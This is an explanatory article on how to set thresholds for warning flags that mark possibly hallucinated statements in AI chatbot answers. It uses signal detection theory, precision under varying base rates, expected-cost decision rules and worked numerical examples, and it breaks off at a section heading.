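# Setting thresholds for hallucination flags shown to users

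## Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes of a flag

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls these hallucinations, which it defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A hallucination detector is a program that estimates how likely a statement is to be a hallucination. Some products show users the result as a yes-or-no warning, or flag, such as a coloured highlight or an icon beside a sentence. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is how high the estimate must be for the flag to appear. A higher threshold leaves more false statements unflagged, while a lower one flags more true statements.

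Some definitions of hallucination are based on falsehood and others on lack of support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse plausible falsehoods but note that hallucination is also commonly defined as text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which lack support in the material supplied with the question, from "extrinsic" ones, which lack support in what the model should have learned in training. The choice of definition determines which flags count as false alarms. Suppose an assistant summarises a contract and adds that the supplier has its head office in Rotterdam, which is true but appears nowhere in the contract. A flag on that sentence is a false alarm if hallucination means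 falsehood, but not if it means lack of support in the contract. A warning for readers has to cover both kinds of failure, so the working definition of a hallucination is a statement by an AI system that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on.

A flag is useful if it helps readers find errors with less checking by suggesting which statements to check. The major chatbots already carry a general notice that they can make mistakes, and OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-5.2*, advises users to double-check answers on anything critical. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, point out that users often accept wrong answers despite such notices. One likely reason is that a general notice applies equally to every sentence. If one statement in twenty is false, a reader who follows the advice has to check about twenty statements for each error found.

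### Where the score comes from

A detector gives each statement a score, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be a hallucination. (Some methods produce a number that runs the other way and needs its sign changed first.) The evidence that takes the least computation to get is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability, so a date with a low probability may be a guess. Another method asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers agree, on the theory that known facts stay the same and invented ones vary. If there is a source document, the detector can compare the statement with it. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) does this with two natural language inference models, which estimate whether one text supports or contradicts another, and passes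 the results to a small classifier. A second language model can also judge the statement, though it may hallucinate too, as *HalluScan* (2026) notes. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, which are the internal activations it uses to compute the next token. The probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives every token a hallucination probability and scores each name or other entity by the highest probability among its tokens.

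Token probabilities and repeated answers measure how sure the model is, which is only a stand-in for whether it is right. A model that has learned the wrong date thoroughly will give it a high probability and repeat it every time, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists this as a case that agreement checks fail to detect. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 such uncertainty scores on four tasks and three small open-weight models, and found that the link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak. (How much current detectors catch is a matter for the benchmark tests.)

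### From score to flag

The threshold is the score at or above which a statement gets a flag. The number is meaningful only for a given detector and kind of text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a default of 0.5, while Goswami and Kurra, using versions of one detector, arrived at 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for question answering and 0.421 for dialogue. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each method on validation data, then freezes it before the main test. The product's maker usually picks the threshold, but Villavicencio and colleagues built an interface that let readers adjust it.

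Once a threshold is set, every statement has one of four outcomes. A flagged hallucination is a hit, and an unflagged one is a miss. A flagged correct statement is a false alarm. An unflagged correct statement is a correct rejection, a term from signal detection theory, and most statements in an ordinary product should be correct rejections.

In a hypothetical example, a detector checks 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and can run at either of two thresholds. At the low threshold, it flags 80% of the false statements and 10% of the correct ones. At the high threshold, it flags 40% of the false statements and 1% of the correct ones.

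| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 20 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 95 | about 10 |
| Correct rejections | 855 | about 940 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 30% | about 68% |
| Share of unflagged statements that are false | about 1.2% | about 3.1% |

The hit rate, also called recall or the true positive rate in papers, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 40 of 50 at the low threshold and 20 of 50 at the high one. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate in papers, is the share of correct statements that the detector flags, 95 of 950 at the low threshold. Together, the two rates make up an operating point. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are hallucinations, 40 of 135 at the low threshold and 20 of about 30 at the high one. The base rate is the share of all statements that are hallucinations. It is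 5% here and doesn't depend on the threshold.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct statements that are flagged. It differs from the share of flags that are wrong, which is what readers experience. At the low threshold, only 10% of correct statements are flagged, but 70% of flags are on correct statements because correct statements far outnumber incorrect ones.

Even so, both thresholds reduce the checking needed to find each error. A reader checks 20 statements per error found without flags, about 3.4 with the low threshold and about 1.5 with the high one. But the high threshold finds only 20 of the errors, and about one in 32 of the statements it leaves unflagged is wrong, compared with one in 87 for the low threshold. Which threshold is preferable depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

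The effect of a flag also depends on what readers do. Compliance means acting on a flag when it appears, for instance by looking the statement up. Reliance means treating a statement as sound because no flag appears. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, whether or not it was flagged. At the low threshold, a reader who complies and relies fully will check 135 statements, catch 40 errors and accept 10 unflagged errors. Because 95 of those 135 checks find no error, real readers may develop alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to warnings after many have proved useless.

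*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common procedure that splits an answer into separate facts, checks each one and combines the results into one score. A product can flag individual facts or the whole answer, and in either case false alarms add up as answers get longer. When OpenAI measured factual errors on ChatGPT traffic, responses from gpt-5-thinking contained about seven correct claims on average. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, and these false alarms are independent, about 52% of answers with seven correct claims would carry at least one. At a 1% false alarm rate, about 7% would.

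### How the base rate changes precision

Precision depends on the detector and on the text it runs on. The relation is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

At a base rate of 5% the odds before any flag are 1 to 19. The low threshold multiplies them by 8 (80% over 10%) and the high threshold by 40, which gives the 30% and 68% in the table. For a flag to be right more often than wrong at this base rate, the hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false alarm rate. That is a demanding condition, and it gets harder as models improve:

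| Base rate | Precision, low threshold | Precision, high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 13% | 54% | 86% |
| 5% | 30% | 68% |
| 1% | 7% | 29% |

The lower three rows roughly span the error rates OpenAI has reported for its own products. With web browsing on, it found errors in 12.9% of the claims made by GPT-4o and 4.5% of those made by gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing, as judged by an AI grader with web access, in five domains that include law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a more recent model, is less useful here because it covers only conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and the company warns against reading those results as production rates. The 5% in the running example is therefore plausible for a chatbot with search, and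 possibly high for the newest models. If a product keeps its detector and threshold while upgrading the underlying model, a larger share of its flags will probably be wrong, unless the detector does better on the errors that remain.

The share of false statements in benchmarks is near or above the highest in the table, so published precision figures are a poor guide to what users would see. Goswami and Kurra report a hit rate of 85% and a precision of 71% on summaries. Their accuracy figure implies that half the test items were hallucinations and that the false alarm rate was about 34%. If both rates carried over to 1,000 statements with 50 false ones, the detector would produce about 43 hits and 327 false alarms, a precision of 12%. The precision of their question-answering detector would fall far less, from 98% to about 76%, because its false alarm rate is under 2%. In *Correctness Is a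 Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report 85% precision for a detector that catches 57% of wrong answers and flags 30% of right ones. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones three to one in that test. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of about 9%.

### Ranking and calibration

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It runs from one corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged, to the opposite corner, where everything is flagged. The low and high thresholds in the example correspond to two points on one such curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Armstrong and colleagues'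 detector reaches an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for a score based on token probabilities.

Another summary, sensitivity (d′), measures how many standard deviations separate the evidence for false statements from the evidence for correct ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Both thresholds in the example give a d′ of about 2.1, so the detector tells false statements from true ones equally well at either threshold, and only its readiness to flag changes. Under the formula's assumptions, this d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93, so the detector in the example is considerably stronger than the one Armstrong and colleagues built.

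Neither summary gives a threshold. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes capping the false alarm rate at a small value and choosing the point on the curve with the highest hit rate under that cap. Goswami and Kurra instead maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, while keeping precision at 70% or higher. Maximising F1 alone can give a very poor threshold. *DECK* (2026) reports six test conditions in which no threshold beat flagging every item. Hallucinations made up about two thirds or more of the items in those conditions. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.8 when the base rate is two thirds, but would give less than 0.1 in the running example.

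The ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the statements, so it doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated. If they are, about 20% of the statements scored at 20% are hallucinations. Halving every calibrated score would make the scores too low without changing the curve. Many raw scores are not calibrated, because a model can give a guess a high probability, and the score that Armstrong and colleagues compute is a position along a line in the model's internal space, not a probability. Goswami and Kurra add a step that maps raw scores onto observed frequencies, after which the average gap between predicted and actual rates is about one percentage point or less on all three of their tasks. With calibrated scores, a product team can choose its threshold as a probability.

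The mapping holds only for the mix of text it was derived from, though. On a benchmark where half the summaries are hallucinations, a summary scored at the threshold of 0.377 has about a 38% chance of being a hallucination. Where the base rate is 5%, the odds shrink by a factor of 19 (if the scores of hallucinated and correct summaries are distributed as before), and the same score corresponds to a chance of about 3%. A product that copied the threshold unchanged would flag summaries at that score even though they are about 97% likely to be correct.

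## Decision theory: the threshold with the lowest expected cost

It can be worth flagging a summary that is 97% likely to be correct. A reader would have to check about 33 such summaries to find one error, but that is worthwhile if each check takes a minute and the error could waste a day's work. In decision theory, the best threshold for comparisons like this is the one with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

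### The rule for a calibrated score

Let p be the calibrated probability that a statement is a hallucination, and give each of the four outcomes a cost. On average, flagging the statement costs p × (cost of a hit) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Leaving it unflagged costs p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a correct rejection). Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct rejection, and C_miss the cost of a miss minus the cost of a hit. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

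$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

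Suppose a reader takes two minutes to check any flagged statement, and an undetected error takes 42 minutes to fix later. A false alarm wastes two minutes. Flagging a real error also takes two minutes but saves 42, so missing one loses a net 40 minutes, as much as 20 false alarms. The threshold that minimizes the expected time lost is the checking time divided by the fixing time, 2/42, or about a 5% probability of error. Ignoring the time spent checking real errors would barely change this threshold, but it matters when errors are quick to fix. If an undetected error took four minutes to fix, the right threshold would be 50%, and ignoring that checking time would lower it to 33%. If it took less than two minutes, no statement would be worth flagging.

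Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A standard German credit dataset comes with a cost table that charges a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. The 1 stands for lost profit, but the table doesn't credit the bank with that profit when a customer repays. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, because the net costs are still 5 and 1 and the bank should still refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default. But it does make cost comparisons between different groups of customers invalid. A product team that compares the cost of errors from one month to the next needs a single baseline for the same reason.

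Costs can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole sum if it approves a fraudulent payment and gains $20 if it refuses one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it about $20 in customer annoyance plus the lost 2% fee. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Similarly, a product should probably flag a drug dose at a lower probability of error than a film's release date, so a single threshold for both is a compromise.

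Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, applied the rule to a classifier that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in data from wearable sensors. In a deliberately simple cost model, the best threshold was 38.1% when a missed case carried a 2.5% yearly risk of stroke, and 21.8% when the risk was 5.5%. Those thresholds treat a miss as about 1.6 and 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Bench also found that adding noise to the sensor data made the classifier's probabilities less reliable. The rule depends on those probabilities, so a 4.8% threshold could be far too strict or too lenient if the score is no longer well calibrated.

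*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes using the same formula instead of a 0.5 cutoff for alerts in security operations centres. It adds a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold. If the costs and probabilities are right, the rule increases expected cost, because the threshold already accounts for the harm of a miss. The rule makes more sense as a safeguard against poor calibration.

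### The rule for an uncalibrated score

If a detector's score isn't calibrated, a team can still find the best threshold from the ROC curve. With a base rate of b, the average cost per statement, compared with perfect flagging, is

$$b\,(1-\text{hit rate})\,C_{miss} + (1-b)\,(\text{false alarm rate})\,C_{FA}$$

Lowering the threshold reduces this cost as long as the hit rate rises fast enough relative to the false alarm rate. That ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, and the break-even slope is

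$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}$$

An ROC curve is usually steep at strict thresholds and flatter at lenient ones, so the best point is where the slope has fallen to this value. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the same formula for alerts in general. The formula includes the base rate, which the rule for a calibrated score omits because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

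Suppose that readers in the running example check every flag and always find the error when they check a hallucination. (Real readers ignore some flags, which signal detection theory can account for.) Going from the high threshold to the low one adds 20 hits and about 85 false alarms, so the low threshold has the lower expected cost if a miss costs more than about 4.3 false alarms. If each check takes two minutes, the low threshold is better when an undetected error wastes more than about ten and a half minutes, since catching the error also takes a two-minute check. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 statements, in units of one false alarm.

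| Net cost of a miss | No flags | High threshold | Low threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | about 40 | 105 | 950 |
| 5 | 250 | about 160 | 145 | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | about 610 | 295 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | about 3,010 | 1,095 | 950 |

Precision at the low threshold is 30%, but this average overstates the value of lowering the threshold. Of the roughly 105 statements that only the low threshold flags, 20 are hallucinations, or 19%. The rule for a calibrated score also gives a threshold of 19% when a miss is 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so the two forms of the rule agree.

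A better language model can change which threshold is best. If the base rate fell to 1% and the detector's two rates stayed the same, the low threshold would be better only if a miss were more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that considers a miss 20 times as bad should therefore switch to the high threshold. If the team used a calibrated score, it would keep the threshold at 4.8% and recalibrate the scores, which would fall. Elkan gives the general formula for this adjustment.

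A real detector can be set to more than two thresholds. If the scores of false and correct statements follow bell curves of equal width, with means 2.1 standard deviations apart, the best threshold for a cost ratio of 20 flags about 86% of hallucinations and 15% of correct statements. Its total cost is about 286, only 3% less than the low threshold's 295. Small errors in the cost ratio therefore add little to the total cost here.

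A weak detector is useful over a much narrower range of cost ratios. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives operating points for a score computed from a model's internal activations. At a cutoff of zero, the score flags 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, these flags are better than no flags only when a miss costs more than about 10 times as much as a false alarm. Above about 31 times, flagging every answer has a lower expected cost. The equivalent range for the low threshold in the running example is 2.4 to 85.

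Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, describes a threshold of this kind as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly designed if its threshold can't change with the stakes. The calculation is easy to automate. The machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, has a tool that searches for the lowest-cost threshold once the user enters the costs. Estimating that threshold reliably from limited data is harder.

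### The costs implied by common defaults

Teams often choose a threshold without mentioning costs. Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the chosen cutoff is still optimal only for a particular cost ratio. The table shows the cost ratios that three common defaults imply in the running example, where the scores again follow bell curves 2.1 standard deviations apart. The last row is for comparison.

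| Rule | Threshold on a calibrated score | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Hits, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cutoff | 50% | 1 | 18 | 7 |
| Highest F1 | about 27% | about 2.7 | 27 | 22 |
| Youden's index | 5% | 19 | 43 | 140 |
| Stated ratio of 20 | 4.8% | 20 | 43 | 145 |

*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) explains that a cutoff of 0.5 on a calibrated score minimises the total number of errors. That is the right aim only if both kinds of error have the same net cost, which means an undetected error costs only as much as two checks. Few product teams would accept that if asked. In the running example, the low threshold produces 105 errors (10 misses and 95 false alarms), so by a plain count it is worse than having no detector, which produces 50 misses.

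Youden's index, popular in medical testing, is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It is 0.70 at the low threshold and 0.39 at the high one. Youden's original article described the index as treating the two errors as equally undesirable, and *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats this description. Smits shows that the description is correct only at a base rate of 50%. The index gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, but in the running example one point of the hit rate is half a false statement and one point of the false alarm rate is 9.5 true statements. The index therefore counts one miss as heavily as 19 false alarms. If the score is calibrated, maximizing the index means flagging every statement with an above-average chance of being false.

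A ratio of 19 may be sensible for some products. Smits thinks Youden's index is reasonable when screening for rare diseases, since a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, and a flag that prompts a quick check is similar. But if the base rate fell to 1%, the implied ratio would rise to 99, even though an undetected error would do the same damage as before. It is easy to assume a cost ratio this way without noticing. In a worked example, *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, chooses the "optimal" risk score by adding sensitivity and specificity, which is Youden's index plus one, and only afterwards says that the relative costs of errors need careful thought.

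*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that on a calibrated score, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. Goswami and Kurra's detector for summaries has an F1 of about 0.77, and half of that is close to the threshold of 0.377 they arrived at. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, so maximising F1 never weights a false alarm more heavily than a miss. It implicitly weights a miss 2/F1 − 1 times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio is 1 for a perfect detector and 19 for one whose best F1 is 0.1. The worse the detector, the more heavily maximising F1 weights misses, for reasons unrelated to readers.

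Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector gives every statement the same score, and so carries no information, flagging everything maximises F1. They also show that when the threshold is set to maximise F1, whether a statement gets a flag depends on the other statements in the batch. A statement with a 10% chance of being false gets one if it is the most likely to be false in its batch, but not if the others each have a 50% chance, because the threshold is then about a third. F1 is useful for comparing detectors on one benchmark, but there is little reason to use it to choose when to warn people.

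### When the costs are uncertain

A team may be confident that a miss costs more than a false alarm without knowing how much more. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, helps by showing which disagreements about costs would change the decision. It uses a quantity called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

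Here N is the number of statements and t is the probability of hallucination at which the team would be indifferent between flagging and not flagging. By the expected-cost rule, t/(1 − t) equals C_FA/C_miss, so the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of hits and subtracts them. Showing no flags has a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots net benefit against t for each option. The detector's cutoff usually changes with t, but with two fixed settings, each gets its own curve.

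In the running example, a team with t at 5% would get a net benefit equivalent to 35 hits per 1,000 statements from the low threshold and 19.5 from the high one. At 20%, the figures are about 16 and 18. The curves cross at 19%, which corresponds to a miss being 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If colleagues disagree about whether a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms or 50, they can choose the low threshold either way. If their estimates run from 2 to 10, the choice depends on who is right, and better data on the harm from each error would be worth collecting. The low threshold has a precision of 30%, so its net benefit is negative when t is above that. Anyone who thinks a flag should be right at least a third of the time would do better with no flags than with the low threshold.

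A team can also recompute the best threshold for several cost ratios. *costream* (2025) does this for wearable fall detectors, counting a missed fall as 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 10, two of the detectors caught 88% and 89% of falls, but one gave 3.6 false alarms an hour and the other 1.7. Raising the ratio didn't always change the best threshold, so a team can sometimes choose one without knowing the exact ratio.

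Neither method can determine the costs, which have to be estimated from records of what errors and checks have cost in particular fields.

### Fixed false alarm budgets

An alternative, the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to set a limit on the false alarm rate and choose the threshold with the highest hit rate within that limit, which avoids having to state costs. In the running example, a limit of 1% gives the high threshold and a limit of 10% gives the low one.

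The main argument for limiting the false-alarm rate is that some costs are unknown or can't decently be priced. Feng and colleagues note that assigning the costs can be "difficult or immoral", and that experts often can't supply them even for severe diseases. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) mentions anxiety and pain as harms of misdiagnosis that are hard to price precisely. A limit also translates easily into workload, since a 1% rate means at most ten false alarms per 1,000 correct statements.

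The expected-cost rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the hundredth may do more harm than the first if it causes alert fatigue. A team that can't model this effect may reasonably use a limit on false alarms as a rough substitute.

*HALMES* (2026) sets thresholds this way for a detector that triggers corrections while a vision-language model writes answers to questions about images. The most conservative budget it compares gave the fewest hallucinations, and larger budgets led to more errors. This is only weak support for strict limits on flags, because a false alarm in that system changes the text, which an unnecessary flag does not do.

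The objection to setting a limit is that it also implies a cost ratio. Under Meyer and Kuchar's formulas for bell-curve scores, the slope of the ROC curve at the high threshold is about 14.5. At a 5% base rate, a 1% limit is therefore optimal only if a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while the 10% limit implies a ratio of about 12. A team that believes a miss is 20 times as bad and also insists on a 1% limit is contradicting itself, unless the limit accounts for a cost missing from that ratio, such as the loss of readers' attention. Anyone who starts from a limit should work out the implied ratio and check whether it is believable.

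With a weak detector, limiting one error rate can also make the other very high. Scurich and colleagues calculate that when d′ is 1, holding one error rate to 1% pushes the other to about 90%. And a threshold that meets the limit on benchmark data may exceed it on new data.

The team also has to decide which error to limit. Feng and colleagues limit the more serious error, which for a legal research tool would probably be misses. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, recommend starting from the risk tolerance of the people responsible for an application and translating it into an error rate. They leave the method of measuring that tolerance for later work. One of their examples is a tolerance of "only 5% hallucination", which could mean two things. If it means that at most 5% of statements may be false, the running example meets it without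 any flags. If it means that at most 5% of hallucinations may go unflagged, a detector with a d′ of 2.1 would have to flag about a third of all correct statements.

### Withholding an answer

A product can also withhold a doubtful statement, for example by answering "I don't know". Suppose again that a check takes two minutes and an undetected error loses the reader 42, and that a correct answer saves ten minutes. If the product shows a statement without a flag, the reader loses 42p minutes on average. If it flags the statement, the reader spends two minutes checking it. If it withholds the statement, the reader loses 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average, because only a correct answer would have saved the ten minutes. The reader therefore loses the least time if the product shows the statement when p is below 4.8%, flags it between 4.8% and 80%, and withholds it above 80%. If readers checked only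 half of the flagged statements, withholding would become the best option at about 29%.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an item instead of classifying it. The system should reject when its best guess is too likely to be wrong, with the limit depending on the relative costs of errors and rejections. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, analyses a version in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, so the system should reject when the chance of error is at least c. The flagging rule above has the same form, with the reader's check as the rejection and c equal to 2/42. Withholding needs a separate threshold because its cost depends on whether the answer was correct. Rejections can also have a fixed budget. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes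 methods that seek the best performance under a maximum rejection rate.

Which answers to withhold depends on the cost of errors as well as the model's uncertainty. Bench compared rejecting the predictions closest to 50% with rejecting those with the highest expected cost. Rejecting by expected cost generally led to lower costs when the system kept most of its predictions and misses cost much more than false alarms. The advantage varied with the amount of noise in the data.

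Chow's rule is optimal if the estimated probabilities are right, and both main objections to it are about cases where they aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that errors in these probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. It tests this on remote-sensing images, but a product could similarly set separate thresholds for dates, quotations and citations.

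Cortes and colleagues object that a cutoff on the model's own confidence may not be the best rejection rule. In their simplest example, the classifier divides a line at one point and is more confident about items further from that point. The items it should reject all lie far out on one side. Any confidence cutoff rejects a band around the dividing point, so it accepts the far-off items and rejects items near the point that would be better to accept. Cortes and colleagues instead train a separate rejection function along with the classifier, which in their experiments could do notably better than the best existing confidence-based method.

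A language model that has firmly learned a wrong date may be as confident in it as in many correct ones, and a threshold on confidence then has to treat them all alike. Calibration makes the model's confidence match the average accuracy of the group, but it can't separate the wrong date from the correct ones. Qian proves a general version of this point: if a detector can't distinguish a set of safe cases from a set of dangerous ones, it must let through the same share of both. The expected-cost rule still gives the best threshold for any calibrated score, but this limitation is a reason to prefer detectors with information that the model's confidence lacks, such as a source document.

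Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the model itself. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each test question and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability q of being right, answering earns an average of q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a 90% target, the model should withhold any answer that has a 10% or higher chance of being wrong. Most benchmarks in effect have a target of zero, since they give no credit for "I don't know" and a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave even partial credit for "I don't know".

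Ideally the penalty would match the harm that mistakes do, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They argue that even an arbitrary target is useful if the question states it, since one model can then be best at every target. A hospital and a trivia app could set different targets for such a model without retraining it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to train models to follow stated targets failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets. The paper introduces RLEC, a training method in which the model learns to adjust its decisions to the stated target without an external rule to convert its confidence into a choice.

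## Signal detection theory: what changes when a reader makes the final judgment

The comparisons so far rest on the assumption that readers check every flagged statement and accept all the others. But readers also use their own knowledge, so they may dismiss a flag on a date they know is right or doubt a sentence that has no flag. Signal detection theory treats the reader as a second detector, with separate evidence and a separate threshold. The best threshold for the flagging system then depends on the reader's evidence and threshold.

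### Two detectors in a row

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement for flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms. An automated monitor compares its evidence with a threshold and either raises an alarm or stays silent. A human who notices the alarm may then examine the data, decide whether the alarm is right, and act. Both work from noisy evidence that is partly correlated between them. Sorkin and Woods showed that the threshold with the best hit and false alarm rates for the alarm alone, which designers usually chose, is not the best one for the alarm and the human together. The joint result depends heavily on how the human monitors, and so on how busy the human is.

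Part of the reason is that if a reader looks only at flagged statements, the pair's hit rate is the detector's hit rate times the reader's. In the running example, a reader who recognises 80% of flagged errors would find 64% of all errors at the low threshold and 32% at the high one. The reader can't recover an error that the detector doesn't flag, but can dismiss a false alarm, given enough time. Time is harder to find at the low threshold, which produces 135 flags per 1,000 statements, compared with about 30 at the high one. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that Sorkin and Woods found that a human with an alarm may outperform a human alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

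*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested a related model in a driving simulator that warned drivers when a gap was too small for overtaking. The threshold optimal for a single decision maker gave no misses but many false alarms. The threshold optimal for the driver and the system as a team gave some misses and no false alarms, and drivers made their best decisions with it. The test was small, but it supports the general prediction that a team needs a different threshold, though it doesn't show that the team's threshold is always stricter.

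### The reader's two cutoffs

Meyer and Kuchar work out how a person should combine an alert with other evidence. Suppose the reader's own evidence is a single number, such as how odd a claim seems, that tends to be higher for false claims. Without flags, the reader judges a claim false if the number is above some cutoff. With flags, the reader needs two cutoffs. The cutoff should be lower for flagged claims, because a flag makes an error more likely before the reader has considered the claim, and higher for unflagged ones, because the absence of a flag makes an error less likely.

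In their example, the alert and the human each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The numbers imply that signals and non-signals are equally common. The evidence averages −0.5 for non-signals and +0.5 for signals. The steps are as follows:

1. Without an alert, the best cutoff is −0.693, the natural logarithm of the cost ratio of one half.
2. The alert's threshold is lenient, so it goes off for 79% of signals and 42% of non-signals. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of a signal by about 1.87. The human's cutoff should fall by the logarithm of that number, 0.63, to −1.321.
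3. Silence occurs for 21% of signals and 58% of non-signals, which divides the odds by about 2.73. The cutoff should rise by 1.01, to 0.313.

With these two cutoffs, the human detects about 88% of signals, the same as without the alert, but the false alarm rate falls from about 58% to 45%. A single detector with a d′ of 1.3 could achieve the same rates.

On the scale of log likelihood ratios, the optimal gap between the two cutoffs is

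$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}\times\frac{1-\text{false alarm rate}}{1-\text{hit rate}}\right)$$

where both rates are the alert's. The gap is zero for an alert that carries no information and infinite for a perfect one. It doesn't depend on the human's skill or on the costs of errors, which affect where both cutoffs lie. The gap is 1.6 in Meyer and Kuchar's example, 3.6 at the low threshold in the running example and 4.2 at the high one.

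Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and readers see flags at the low threshold. A reader should then skip checking a flagged statement only if their own evidence is at least eight times as typical of true statements as of false ones. They should check an unflagged statement only if their evidence is at least four times as typical of false statements as of true ones. People seem to shift in the right direction. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) found that participants needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it.

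### How much the pair can gain

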